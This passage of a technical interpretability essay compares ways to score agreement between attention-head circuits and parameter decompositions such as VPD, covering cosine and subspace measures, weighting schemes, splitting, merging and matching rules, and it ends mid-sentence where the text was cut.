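Overlap scores count two units as either a match or a miss, but two directions can partially match. In GPT-2 small, the edge from head 8.6 to head 9.9 seems to run through only one or two of head 8.6's 64 dimensions. Suppose a decomposition has a subcomponent that writes in a direction 25 degrees from the main one of these dimensions. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.91, and an overlap score loses that information whether it counts them as a match or a miss.

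### Frobenius cosine

The Frobenius cosine of two matrices of the same shape is the ordinary cosine after writing each matrix out as one long vector:

$$S(M,N)=\frac{\langle M,N\rangle_F}{\lVert M\rVert_F\,\lVert N\rVert_F},\qquad \langle M,N\rangle_F=\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}N_{ij}.$$

It runs from −1 to 1 and ignores size, so a weight group that is ten times too small can still score 1. For two rank-one matrices, the inner product splits into a write part and a read part, $\langle uv^\top,u'v'^\top\rangle_F=(u^\top u')(v^\top v')$. Dividing by the norms gives

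$$S(uv^\top,u'v'^\top)=\cos(u,u')\,\cos(v,v').$$

| Read cosine | Write cosine | Frobenius cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| −0.90 | −0.90 | 0.81 |

The second and third rows show why to report both factors. In the second row, the weight group's input direction matches the circuit's exactly, but its output direction is different. In the third, neither direction resembles the circuit's. The product is 0.10 in both cases, but someone trying to repair the comparison would handle them quite differently.

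The product also makes good matches look worse than they are. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart in the other run. The average cosine was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, but 0.28 for whole rank-one matrices. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore much stricter for the whole matrix than for either direction alone.

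Comparing only input directions or only output directions is too lenient for an agreement score. To check whether larger decompositions merely split the parts of smaller ones, Bushnaq and colleagues matched parts by their output directions, counting any cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. This method suits a comparison with transcoders, which also have output directions. But if it were used to score agreement, two subcomponents that write in the same direction in response to unrelated inputs would count as a match.

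As the last row shows, the sign of each factor is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both $u$ and $v$ leaves the matrix unchanged. The sign of the product matters for SPD and VPD, where −0.8 means that the group pushes the output the opposite way, but it doesn't matter for L3D. Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on a toy network that represents five features in two dimensions, and found directions almost perfectly parallel to the true ones, though some pointed the opposite way. A signed score would give those reversed directions nearly −1, so scoring L3D's directions requires the absolute value.

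At higher ranks, the Frobenius cosine no longer splits into two factors. Let $M=u_1v_1^\top+u_2v_2^\top$ and $N=u_1v_2^\top+u_2v_1^\top$, where the $u$'s are perpendicular to each other and so are the $v$'s. $M$ and $N$ read from the same plane and write to the same plane, but they pair the directions differently, so their Frobenius cosine is 0. The read and write subspaces therefore need their own scores.

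### Principal angles and projection overlap

*Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions* (Ye and Lim, 2014) defines the principal angles between two subspaces one at a time. The first is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between unit vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, and the number of angles equals the dimension of the smaller subspace. If the columns of $A$ and $B$ are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of $A^\top B$, so one SVD gives all of them. If a distance between subspaces of equal dimension doesn't change when the whole space rotates, it must be a function of these angles.

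Projection overlap averages their squared cosines. For subspaces of dimensions $k$ and $l$,

$$\Omega=\frac{1}{\min(k,l)}\sum_i\cos^2\theta_i=\frac{\lVert A^\top B\rVert_F^2}{\min(k,l)}.$$

$\Omega$ has the same weakness as the overlap coefficient. If an edge uses two dimensions and the matched subcomponents span ten dimensions that include those two, $\Omega$ is 1. Ye and Lim's distance is also zero when one subspace contains the other. Dividing the sum in $\Omega$ by $k$ and by $l$ separately gives two directed scores, like recall and precision. In this example, the scores are 1.0 for the edge's subspace and 0.2 for the decomposition's. *Volume of Metric Balls in High-Dimensional Complex Grassmann Manifolds* (2015) describes an equivalent remedy, which adds a 90-degree angle for every missing dimension.

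Pairs of subspaces with the same average overlap can also match in different ways. For example, one pair of four-dimensional subspaces might have angles of 0, 0, 90 and 90 degrees, while another has four angles of 45 degrees. Both pairs have an overlap of 0.5, but the first shares two directions exactly and the second shares none. *The Role of Principal Angles in Subspace Classification* (2015) similarly reports that classifiers' errors depend less on the aggregate distance than on the individual angles. The largest angle alone is no better than an average, since it would score the first pair as a total mismatch. With a handful of dimensions, it is easy to list all the angles.

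Projection overlap counts every dimension equally, even when a group has two almost parallel read directions and the second dimension of the plane they span may be little more than noise. One alternative is to compare the Gram matrices $M^\top M$ (for reading) and $MM^\top$ (for writing) by Frobenius cosine, which takes the strength of each direction into account. Suppose two rank-two matrices each have singular values of 3 and 1, and share one read direction while their other read directions are perpendicular. If the shared direction is the strong one in both matrices, the read score is 81/82, or 0.99. If it is the weak one in both, the score is 1/82, or 0.01. The projection overlap is 0.5 in either case. The Gram score may exaggerate differences in strength, because a direction three times as strong counts 81 times as much.

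### Weighting by data

Neither score takes account of which directions the activations actually use. Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the activations entering a weight matrix. Multiplying both matrices by $C^{1/2}$ before taking the Frobenius cosine gives

$$S_C(M,N)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(MCN^\top)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(MCM^\top)\,\operatorname{tr}(NCN^\top)}}.$$

The numerator is the dot product of the outputs $Mx$ and $Nx$, averaged over the data after subtracting the mean from $x$. Directions in which the data never vary contribute nothing. For rank-one matrices, the score is still a product of two factors. The write cosine is unchanged, and the read cosine becomes the correlation between the activations $v^\top x$ and $v'^\top x$.

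The correction can be large. Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along another, and two read directions are proportional to (1, 3) and (−1, 3). Their plain cosine is 0.80, mainly because they agree on the low-variance axis, but their activations on the data have a correlation of −0.83.

Computing $C$ on general text tests whether two groups do the same job throughout the model, while computing it on the task's own prompts tests only whether they do so on the task. A hundred prompts at one position give a covariance matrix of rank at most 99, so at least 669 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions would have no weight. For a circuit found by patching, one could instead use the differences $x'-x$ between paired inputs, which restricts the comparison to what patching could detect. Once the mean is subtracted, a subcomponent with the same activation on every token has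 no variance, so it does not affect the score even if the network relies on it.

A more basic objection to ignoring directions that the data don't use comes from *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026). Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues planted a backdoor in a small network that reads house numbers by adding a small black diamond and the label 9 to some images during part of training. They then measured how sharply various similarity scores distinguished versions of the network before the change from versions after it.

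| Similarity score | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine of the flattened weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The backdoor barely shows up on clean data, and only someone who already knows the trigger can supply images with the diamond. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose tensor similarity, which needs no data. It computes from the weights how well two networks' outputs would agree on average over Gaussian random inputs. It works only for networks built from sums and products, which excludes ordinary transformers like GPT-2. For a single matrix without a bias, though, this average is the unweighted Frobenius cosine. The unweighted score therefore measures agreement over inputs that vary equally in all directions, and is worth keeping next to the weighted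 one. If the unweighted score is low and the weighted one is high, the two groups agree on the data but could differ on other inputs.

### Weighting by curvature

Data weighting corrects the read side only. Two groups may write in perpendicular directions that later layers treat alike, or in similar directions of which later layers use only the part that differs. Curvature weighting deals with both cases by using the Hessian or the Fisher matrix as the inner product:

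$$\langle M,N\rangle_H=\operatorname{vec}(M)^\top H\,\operatorname{vec}(N),$$

where vec writes a matrix as one long vector. Dividing by the two norms, as before, gives a similarity. Suppose each of two small weight changes raises the loss by 0.01. If their similarity is 0, making both changes raises it by 0.02. If their similarity is 1, it rises by 0.04, because together they amount to one change of twice the size and the loss grows with the square. This holds only for small changes at a point where the slope is about zero, and deleting a whole subcomponent is often not a small change.

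The Fisher matrix is the safer choice because the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, which may leave a direction without a real length. With the K-FAC approximation, $F\approx G\otimes A$, the inner product of two rank-one matrices once again has a write part and a read part:

$$\langle uv^\top,u'v'^\top\rangle_F=(u^\top G\,u')(v^\top A\,v').$$

The subscript here stands for Fisher, not Frobenius. Setting $G$ to the identity recovers data weighting, except that K-FAC normally computes $A$ without subtracting the mean. To estimate $G$, Merullo and colleagues sample each next token from the model's predictions instead of taking it from the text. The definition of the Fisher matrix requires sampling this way, which also removes the need for labels. K-FAC treats each weight matrix separately and averages activations and gradients independently, so it misses cases where the gradient is large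 only when a particular activation is present.

This score measures effects. Two subcomponents that raise the probability of "her" by unrelated routes can have a write similarity near 1, because the gradients respond to both in the same way. Counting this as agreement is reasonable if the circuit specifies only that something at this point promotes "her", but misleading if it specifies a particular route. The score is also unstable in flat directions, where it divides one tiny number by another. Adding a small multiple of the identity to $F$ prevents this, but makes the score approach the plain cosine where the curvature is low.

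### When the same matrix defined the groups

Merullo and colleagues build their weight groups from the eigenvectors of $G$ and $A$. If one then scores those groups with $G\otimes A$ as the inner product, part of the result follows from the algebra. Write $N_{ij}=u_i^\top N v_j$ for the part of a circuit's matrix $N$ that lies along the group $u_iv_j^\top$, whose curvature is $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The similarity is

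$$\frac{\sqrt{\lambda_i\mu_j}\;N_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{k,l}\lambda_k\mu_l\,N_{kl}^2}},$$

so the groups with the highest curvature get the largest bonus, and those are the ones that the method ranks first. Suppose a circuit's matrix has 10 percent of its squared norm along a group with curvature 100 and the rest in directions with curvature 1. The plain cosine with that group is 0.32 and the curvature-weighted one is 0.96. Any other matrix with a tenth of its squared norm there would score the same, whatever task it came from.

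Estimating $G$ and $A$ on fresh text removes sampling coincidences but doesn't help much, because the same directions will have high curvature in the new text. Data weighting is half circular for these groups, since their read directions are eigenvectors of $A$. The remaining options are the plain Frobenius cosine and a $G$ computed from gradients of the circuit's own metric, but that $G$ is a poor choice if the circuit came from edge attribution patching. L3D has a milder form of the problem, since the gradients it reconstructs are closely related to those that make up the Fisher matrix.

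The objection is weaker for SPD and VPD because they don't use curvature to define their parts. But their training penalises changes in the output, which the Fisher matrix also measures.

### Heads that attend to the previous token

In the second attention layer of VPD's four-layer model, one query–key pair of subcomponents drives attention to recent tokens in most of the six heads. Bushnaq and colleagues used several of these scores to investigate whether those heads copy the same or different information forward.

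For each head, they took $W_{OV}=W_OW_V$, the matrix that maps what the head reads to what it writes, and weighted it by the principal axes of the activations. They computed read and write Gram matrices from the weighted matrices and compared every pair of heads by Frobenius cosine. They also compared the raw $W_{OV}$ matrices, since two heads can read from the same subspace and write to the same subspace but map directions between them differently. They compared each result with the similarity of random matrices, which is well above zero for Gram matrices of this size. They left out one head that seemed uninvolved in the behaviour.

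The read similarities were close to the random level or slightly below it, and the write similarities were close to it or slightly above. Compared with the head with the strongest previous-token attention, two of the other heads read from subspaces about as similar as chance would give, and the rest read from much less similar ones. Among the raw matrices, only the pair of heads 1 and 2 was noticeably more similar than random, yet those two seemed to write to quite different subspaces. This is less odd given that two random raw matrices have a cosine of about zero on average, so even a slight alignment stands out, and that the raw comparison had no data weighting.

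Bushnaq and colleagues call these effects very weak and conclude only that the heads may read different information, perhaps so that the layer can carry more information than one head could. The phrase "non-overlapping subspaces" in their section heading is a stronger claim. Similarity at the random level means that the heads overlap about as much as unrelated heads, which still overlap.

They had planned to weight only by tokens on which the key subcomponent matters. This changed almost nothing for this behaviour, because the subcomponent matters on 99.8 percent of tokens. It made a real difference for a second behaviour, attention to earlier punctuation and line breaks, whose key subcomponent matters on 16 percent of tokens. For that behaviour too, the heads read from subspaces that were not very similar and wrote to subspaces somewhat more similar than random ones.

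Because the weighting covers only the heads' inputs, the write score reflects how strongly the data drive each output direction, but not whether any later layer reads it. Two heads could write to different subspaces that the next layer treats as the same signal, or share a subspace that nothing uses. Weighting the write side by $G$ would distinguish these cases, as would ablating the heads' outputs one subspace at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues report neither test for this behaviour.

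## Scoring a mechanism spread across several components

In the VPD model, head 1 of layer 1 (counting both from zero) looks like a textbook previous-token head. On average it puts about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token, so someone building a circuit from heads would probably assign the behaviour to it. But other heads, including several in the same layer, also attend to the previous token a good deal. The query–key pair behind this attention, which Bushnaq and colleagues label q:316 and k:329, has weights in several heads.

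Like k:329, q:316 has causal importance on almost every token (96.7 percent). Their static interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, in head 1 and other heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the layer's query subcomponents one at a time, only ablating q:316 clearly weakened attention to recent tokens. That test isn't very specific, because q:316 also interacts with k:119, the key subcomponent for punctuation and line breaks. A more specific test subtracts only the term for q:316 and k:329 from the attention scores. On the prompts they examined, this also removed the attention to recent tokens across heads.

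Comparing the node for head 1 with this pair will give only a partial match, because much of each subcomponent lies outside head 1. The score alone doesn't show whether the circuit is missing heads or the decomposition has lumped several mechanisms together.

### Four causes of a many-to-one match

When a circuit has one node where a decomposition has four weight groups, the decomposition may have split a single mechanism without good reason, which is a fault in the decomposition. The other three possible explanations are facts about the network. The mechanism may need several directions at once, so that no rank-one group could hold it. Several heads may each compute part of it. Or the network may hold redundant copies of the mechanism, any of which would be enough alone.

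The main way to tell them apart is to ablate each group separately, then all of them together.

| Cause | How the groups look | Ablating one group | Ablating all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split mechanism | Nearly parallel, or more numerous than the dimensions they span | Weakens the behaviour by that group's share | Removes the behaviour, by about the sum of the separate effects |
| Rank above one | Different directions in the same matrix | Damages some inputs, or some of the information, more than the rest | Removes the behaviour on all inputs |
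| Joint computation | Pieces in different heads | Weakens the behaviour, or breaks it if every piece is needed | Removes the behaviour |
| Redundant copies | Similar effects, often in different places | Changes little | Does far more damage than the sum of the separate effects |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes such combinations as gates. In an AND gate, a component needs both inputs, so removing either does as much damage as removing both. In an OR gate, either input is enough, so the behaviour fails only when both are removed. In an ADDER gate, the inputs add up, so each removal does part of the damage. Redundant copies form an OR gate. Joint computation can be an AND or an ADDER, and splitting usually gives an ADDER.

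Whether two components appear to overlap can depend on whether their effects are measured in probability or log-odds. On the bracket prompt "< u , v >", deleting one MLP subcomponent from the full VPD model lowers the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.158, deleting another lowers it to 0.243, and deleting both lowers it to 0.046. The separate drops of 0.389 and 0.304 add up to much more than the joint drop of 0.501, which suggests overlap, but the joint drop couldn't have exceeded 0.547 because a probability can't fall below zero. In log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the separate drops are 1.86 and 1.32 and the joint drop is 3.22, almost exactly their sum. Log-odds are the better default because components add their contributions to the logits, apart from normalisation. Even in log-odds, an additive result doesn't mean that the pathways are separate. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one of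 these two subcomponents partly feeds the other's pathway.

Testing pairs isn't always enough. If a network holds three copies of a mechanism and any one suffices, removing two does no damage. Four groups have only 15 non-empty subsets, so it is practical to test them all.

#### Splitting or higher rank

Ablation often can't separate a split mechanism from one of higher rank, because the effects may add up in both. The directions are more informative. Let $M$ be the mechanism's weight matrix and $G_1,\dots,G_4$ the groups that sum to it. The share of the mechanism that group $j$ holds is

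$$p_j=\frac{\langle G_j,M\rangle_F}{\langle M,M\rangle_F}.$$

If each of the four groups is $M/4$, its share is 0.25 and its Frobenius cosine with $M$ is 1. If the groups are instead perpendicular matrices of equal Frobenius norm, each still has a share of 0.25, but its cosine is 0.5. Only the parallel groups could be replaced by a single group without changing the rank.

Splitting can also produce pieces that aren't parallel. Bushnaq and colleagues describe how a mechanism that needs two subcomponents could be split into many, all in the same plane, each pointing at a different training activation, with only one marked as important at a time. No two of these need have a high cosine similarity, but the split can be detected because there are far more of them than the two dimensions they span.

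When the rank really is higher, the groups should carry different information. The eleven value subcomponents in the toy induction model are probably an example, since they have to distinguish 128 tokens. Vigouroux and Sharkey describe a mechanism as made of rank-one subcomponents, so finding more than one isn't evidence of a fault.

#### Joint computation or redundancy

*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) describes an unusually clear case of joint computation in a three-head attention model trained on two regression tasks. The solution, read from the weights, uses every head for both tasks, and one head has a positive role in one task and a negative role in the other. Assigning each head to a single task would therefore be wrong. The paper predicts this kind of sharing whenever the number of heads is more than two but less than twice the number of tasks.

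Such cases are harder to establish in language models. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of factual recall, often finds many heads that seem to do the same thing on part of the data, and counts this as some evidence that heads share tasks in a compressed way. Redundant copies would look the same until someone ablated the heads together. The paper also notes that the researchers who proposed the idea later decided their own toy example didn't quite qualify.

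Christensen and Smith report a possible case of redundancy in GPT-2 small. They decomposed the model using two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and a similar one about Tiger Woods and golf. Two subcomponents in the first MLP were active only on parts of Bryant's name, one on "obe" and the other on "Bryant". Suppressing both lowered the probability of "basketball" more than suppressing either one alone. For Woods, a single subcomponent on the surname was enough. They suggest that "Kobe" already points to basketball, whereas "Tiger" usually isn't a name. That would make the two subcomponents for Bryant's name partial backups for each other. But suppressing both would also have a larger effect if their contributions simply added up, so the claim of redundancy needs a joint effect larger than the sum of the individual effects.

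Whether two groups are redundant can depend on the prompts. In the VPD model, the two key subcomponents that work with the query subcomponent for verbs like "is" both respond to "it", so they look like backups on "it is". But only one of them responds strongly on "there is", and only the other draws attention to "it" in "make it probable". If a task contained only "it is" prompts, these two partly specialised subcomponents could therefore look redundant.

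### When one group holds several mechanisms

Merging is the opposite of splitting: one weight group matches several circuit nodes that have unrelated functions. A single ablation that damages two unrelated tasks, on inputs that have nothing else in common, is evidence of merging.

Limiting groups to rank one doesn't prevent merging. If two mechanisms write in the same direction $u$ but read different directions, their sum is

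$$uv_1^\top+uv_2^\top=u(v_1+v_2)^\top,$$

which still has rank one. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions. A subcomponent would do one job when its activation was strongly positive and an unrelated job when it was strongly negative, so it helps to check those two sets of inputs separately.

One theoretical construction fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide, with one circuit active at a time. Groups of eight circuits share the same starting or target neurons, and each group's sum has rank one. Optimizing a decomposition only to use few parts per input doesn't favor separating the eight, because it would use one part either way.

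VPD's frequency penalty favors separate subcomponents over a merged one. For a subcomponent that is fully important at $s$ positions, the penalty is about $s\log_2(1+s)$. A merged subcomponent that is important at 512 of 1,024 positions has a penalty of about 4,610. Two separate subcomponents with 256 positions each have a total penalty of about 4,100, which is 11 percent less. The other sparsity penalty is the same in both cases. When Bushnaq and colleagues set the frequency penalty too low, they tended to get fewer subcomponents with too many functions.

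### Coverage, purity and fragmentation

Suppose a circuit's mechanism consists of 100 equal units of weight, and a decomposition splits them into four groups of 25 that contain nothing else. Matching the mechanism to any one group gives a Jaccard score of 25/100, or 0.25. That looks like a poor match, even though the four groups together contain exactly the mechanism's weights.

Coverage adds up the shares $p_j$ of all the matched groups, which here gives 1.0. Fragmentation is

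$$N=\frac{1}{\sum_j \hat p_j^{\,2}},\qquad \hat p_j=\frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k},$$

so four equal shares give $1/(4\times 0.25^2)=4$. With shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, fragmentation would be only 1.9, because one group holds most of the mechanism. Purity is the share of the matched groups' contents that belongs to the mechanism, and here it is also 1.0.

Merging can produce the same Jaccard score. If one group of 100 units holds this mechanism and three others, each with 25 units, the score is again 25/100. An ordinary mismatch can also produce this score. If a mechanism and a group have 100 units each and share 40, they cover 160 units in total, so the score is 40/160.

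| Situation | One-to-one Jaccard | Coverage | Purity | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four groups with a quarter of the mechanism each | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 |
| One group with this mechanism and three others | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1 |
| One group that partly overlaps the mechanism | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |

The first column alone doesn't distinguish these cases, and neither would an average of the other three, so those three measures should be reported separately. They still don't show why fragmentation is high. Splitting, higher rank, joint computation and redundancy can all produce the values in the top row, so the ablations are needed to tell them apart.

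A group that pushes against the mechanism has a negative share, which can make the fragmentation score invalid. For example, shares of 1.5 and −0.5 add up to full coverage but give a fragmentation of 0.4, although the minimum possible is one group. Taking absolute values before normalising gives 1.6 instead, but the negative share is still worth reporting. Coverage can also be wrong when the shares come from ablation effects instead of weights. If the groups contain redundant copies of the mechanism, ablating any one copy has an effect near zero, so the shares add up to almost no coverage even though the groups contain the whole mechanism. Coverage then has to be measured by ablating the groups together.

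### Matching rules

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one assignment of groups to mechanisms with the highest total similarity. It suits two inventories whose items should correspond one to one. When they don't, the algorithm leaves fragments unmatched, and it may give a mechanism its second-best group because assigning the best one to another mechanism yields a higher total.

Matching each item to its closest counterpart avoids that, but several items can then share the same counterpart. Bushnaq and colleagues compare decompositions from different random seeds this way. If one run splits a mechanism into four parallel pieces and another keeps it whole, all four pieces match the whole one best and score close to 1, so the average similarity would not reflect the split at all.

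Many-to-one matching compares a mechanism with the union of several groups, so it gives full credit in the example of four quarters. It can also compare one group with a union of mechanisms. Many-to-many measures allow both at once.

B-cubed, a measure from clustering evaluation, scores each unit of weight separately. A unit's precision is the share of its decomposition group that belongs to its mechanism, and its recall is the share of its mechanism that lies in its group. Both are then averaged over all units. Splitting lowers recall and merging lowers precision, so reporting both values distinguishes the two errors. Reporting only their harmonic mean can lose this distinction, since it is 0.40 for both the four quarters and the merged group. A version for overlapping groups compares the number of groups each pair of units shares with the number of mechanisms the pair shares.

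Optimal transport assigns weight to the groups and the mechanisms, then finds the way to move one set of weights onto the other with the least total dissimilarity. A mechanism can receive weight from many groups, so the transport plan shows which groups hold each mechanism. The score depends heavily on how dissimilarity is defined. Suppose four groups each contain a quarter of one mechanism and nothing else. If dissimilarity is one minus the share of the group that lies in the mechanism, the total is zero. If it is one minus the Jaccard score, each quarter has a dissimilarity of 0.75, and the final similarity is 0.25, the same as with one-to-one matching. Standard optimal transport also moves the weight of groups that have no counterpart, though some versions allow weight to stay behind for a fixed penalty.

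| Measure | Four groups with a quarter each | One group with four mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one Jaccard | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Jaccard with a union of groups | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| B-cubed precision | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| B-cubed recall | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Optimal transport, priced by the share outside the mechanism | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The omega index is for clusters that overlap, as the behaviours in layer 1 do. Attention to recent tokens uses q:316 with k:329, while attention to earlier punctuation uses q:316 with k:119. For each pair of units, the index counts how many clusters contain both, and the two descriptions agree on that pair if their counts are equal. It then corrects for chance:

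$$\omega=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}}.$$

Suppose a clustering puts q:316 with k:329 and leaves k:119 alone. It agrees with the two overlapping behaviours on two of the three pairs. Chance agreement is 4/9, so the index is 0.4. A clustering that puts all three subcomponents together also agrees on two pairs, but its chance agreement is 2/3, so its index is 0.

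The index gives no partial credit for a count that is nearly right. If two units share three mechanisms, finding two shared groups is as wrong as finding none. The index also doesn't show whether the error was splitting or merging, so B-cubed or the separate measures of coverage, purity and fragmentation are more useful for diagnosis. For a single circuit, many-to-one matching with those three measures is usually enough. The many-to-many measures are worth using when several circuits share subcomponents.

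### Putting a price on unions

A union with no size limit can cover any circuit in the model, even an invented one, because SPD's parts add up to the original weights and the union can include all of them. Smaller unions can also match a circuit by chance. The 48 live key subcomponents in layer 1 have about 280 trillion subsets, and a search for the best one will find a fairly good match for many targets, so the search also has to run on random unions.

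Choosing the union with the highest Jaccard score gives some protection against including unrelated units, but less than it seems. If groups don't overlap, adding one with $i$ units inside the mechanism and $o$ units outside raises the score whenever $i/o$ exceeds the current score. A group that is half unrelated has a ratio of 1, so adding it raises the score unless the match is already perfect. In the earlier example, the three groups that each contain only a quarter of the mechanism score 0.75 together. Adding a group with the last 25 units and 25 unrelated ones raises the score to 0.80.

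A fixed price per group, or per unit of rank, discourages such additions, though someone has to choose it. VPD's clustering step offers a more principled price through minimum description length, the idea that the best description is the one that takes the fewest bits. Its cost for a set of $k$ components is

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\big(\log_2 k+\alpha\, r_i\big),$$

where $s_i$ is the number of positions at which component $i$ is important and $r_i$ is its total rank. A component counts as important wherever any of its subcomponents is. Each time, one pays $\log_2 k$ bits to name the component and $\alpha r_i$ to describe its matrices.

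VPD has 9,972 live subcomponents, so naming one takes 13.3 bits. Suppose four of them are always important together, at 1,000 positions. Merging them into one component reduces the number of names needed from 4,000 to 1,000, which saves about 40,000 bits and leaves the rank term at $4{,}000\alpha$. Now add an unrelated subcomponent that is important at 1,000 other positions. This saves no names, but the description must now include five matrices each time the enlarged component is used, which adds $5{,}000\alpha$. With $k$ held fixed, the first merge therefore reduces the total description length and the second increases it, for any positive $\alpha$.

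For two subcomponents that are important equally often, Bushnaq and colleagues derive a simple rule. Let $c$ be the probability that one is important when the other is. Merging them lowers the cost if

$$\alpha<\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}.$$

Setting $\alpha$ to about 6.6 would therefore merge pairs that are important together more than half the time, while a threshold of 90 percent needs an $\alpha$ of about 60. The full algorithm starts with every subcomponent on its own and repeatedly merges a pair, choosing at random among the few pairs that give the shortest description length when merged, so that one bad early merge doesn't determine the final clustering. It continues until a single component is left, then goes back to the point where merging stopped reducing the description length. Bushnaq and colleagues say they didn't tune $\alpha$ carefully, and they rarely used the clusters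 in their analysis.

When $k$ can change, merging unrelated subcomponents can reduce the total description length. Every merge shortens the list of components, so naming each remaining component takes slightly fewer bits. With 205 important subcomponents per position, this saves about 0.03 bits per position. Merging two subcomponents that never act together adds $2\alpha f$ bits per position, where $f$ is the fraction of positions where each is important. At $\alpha=1$, the algorithm would initially merge two such subcomponents if each is important on fewer than about 1.5 percent of positions. At $\alpha=6.6$, the limit is about 0.2 percent. For an agreement score, it is safer to keep $k$ fixed while building the union.

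The cost would readily merge q:316 with k:329 because both are important almost everywhere, but it would also merge two always-important subcomponents with unrelated functions. Each subcomponent can also belong to only one cluster, so q:316 can't be grouped with both k:329 and k:119. A merged cluster is therefore a candidate mechanism that still needs to be tested by ablating its subcomponents together.

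VPD's instability across seeds doesn't seem to come mainly from runs splitting the same mechanisms differently. If it did, merging the pieces should make the runs much more alike, but the average best similarity rises only from 0.28 for rank-one subcomponents to 0.32 for clustered components. This evidence is weak because $\alpha$ was not tuned.

### Evidence on whether VPD splits

Bushnaq and colleagues tested for splitting by running VPD with half, one, two and four times the number of subcomponents available in the main decomposition. The number that stayed live was between 6,500 and 7,000 in all four runs, and sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed either. Transcoders on the same model behaved very differently. Their counts of live features grew roughly in line with dictionary size when it went from about 4,000 to 32,000. (The main decomposition's figure of 9,972 comes from a different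 definition of live, based on average causal importance instead of how often a subcomponent is active.)

This is expected, because the random and adversarial masks penalise needless splitting by switching unused pieces back on. Transcoders have no such test, so a larger dictionary can replace a general feature with several specialised ones without penalty.

A second comparison matched parts between small and large versions. Of the live features in the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0 percent had more than one match in the larger one. For VPD, only 2.7 percent of the subcomponents in the half-size run had more than one match in the run with four times the base capacity. Some of this difference may come from VPD subcomponents that have no match at all, because VPD's runs match poorly in general. A match required a cosine above 0.5 between output directions, and the average best cosine between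 VPD runs with different seeds was 0.48. The flat count is therefore better evidence against splitting than the low percentage, although the count could also stay flat if every run split its mechanisms to the same degree.

Nor does a constant count rule out merging. A method that lumped pairs of mechanisms together at every capacity would pass the test easily.

It is also unclear how well the result holds for larger models. Cao and colleagues applied VPD to one MLP matrix in Gemma-2-2B. The tokens on which two VPD components were active had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for their own method. They interpret high overlap as a sign of redundant components. But the same VPD components scored 0.20, exactly chance, on a test of whether a language model could spot an example that didn't belong. VPD may have failed to find meaningful parts in this matrix, in which case the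 overlap is weak evidence about splitting. A comparison on a new model therefore seems to require repeating the capacity test on that model.

### Is the circuit too coarse, or the decomposition merged?

The low score between head 1 and the previous-token pair has two defensible readings, and they assign the fault to opposite sides.

On one reading, heads are too coarse and too arbitrary as units. Removing the interaction of one subcomponent pair changes several heads at once, and head 1 also takes part in attention to punctuation, so heads and behaviours do not match one to one. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) supports this from outside parameter decomposition. It replaces heads with learned attention units and finds that about a quarter of these units are spread over more than one head. Someone who accepts this reading should keep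 the subcomponents as the reference and count the other heads as missing from the circuit.

On the other reading, VPD has merged distinct heads. If five heads had five independent mechanisms that happened to read the same direction, a single query subcomponent could hold them all, because its write direction has a separate piece for each head. VPD distinguishes mechanisms by when they matter, and these would all matter on nearly every token. Splitting them would make five subcomponents important at each position instead of one, so the sparsity penalties would favour keeping them together. This reading fits the weak evidence that the heads copy information from different subspaces, and the finding that most learned attention units in the low-rank study were not spread over several heads.

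Cao and colleagues provide another counterexample to the view that heads are the wrong units. In the "Mary and John" circuit, their method found a component in head 3.0 that detects the repeated name and an induction component in head 5.5. Both feed the mechanism in head 8.6 that suppresses the repeated name, much as in the head-level circuit. However, they searched for components that match known head roles, so their result doesn't show how many other components extend beyond a single head.

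Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of q:316's effect is in head 1 and 12 percent is in each of the other five heads. The subcomponent's fragmentation over heads is then 4.3. The circuit has a coverage of 0.40 when the subcomponent is the reference, and the subcomponent has a purity of 0.40 when the head is the reference. It makes sense to report the comparison both ways and to score the query and key weights separately from the value and output weights. The heads could share one rule for where to attend while each copies something different, in which case both readings would be partly right.

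One could partly settle this by deleting q:316's write direction in one head at a time, then in all heads together, and recording which predictions get worse. If each deletion harms a different set of predictions, the heads are doing separate jobs and the decomposition has merged them. If the deletions harm the same predictions and their effects add up, the heads are computing one thing jointly. If only the joint deletion harms predictions, the heads hold redundant copies.

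## Matched random baselines and realistic ceilings

Suppose a circuit and a decomposition each give a list of 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads for the same task, and 10 heads appear on both lists. Their Jaccard score is 10/42, or 0.24. To judge that score, we need to know what two unrelated lists would score and how similar each method's own lists are across two runs.

### Overlap by chance

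If the circuit has $a$ of the network's $N$ units, a randomly chosen unit belongs to it with probability $a/N$. A random list of $b$ units therefore shares $ab/N$ units with the circuit on average. The number shared follows the hypergeometric distribution,

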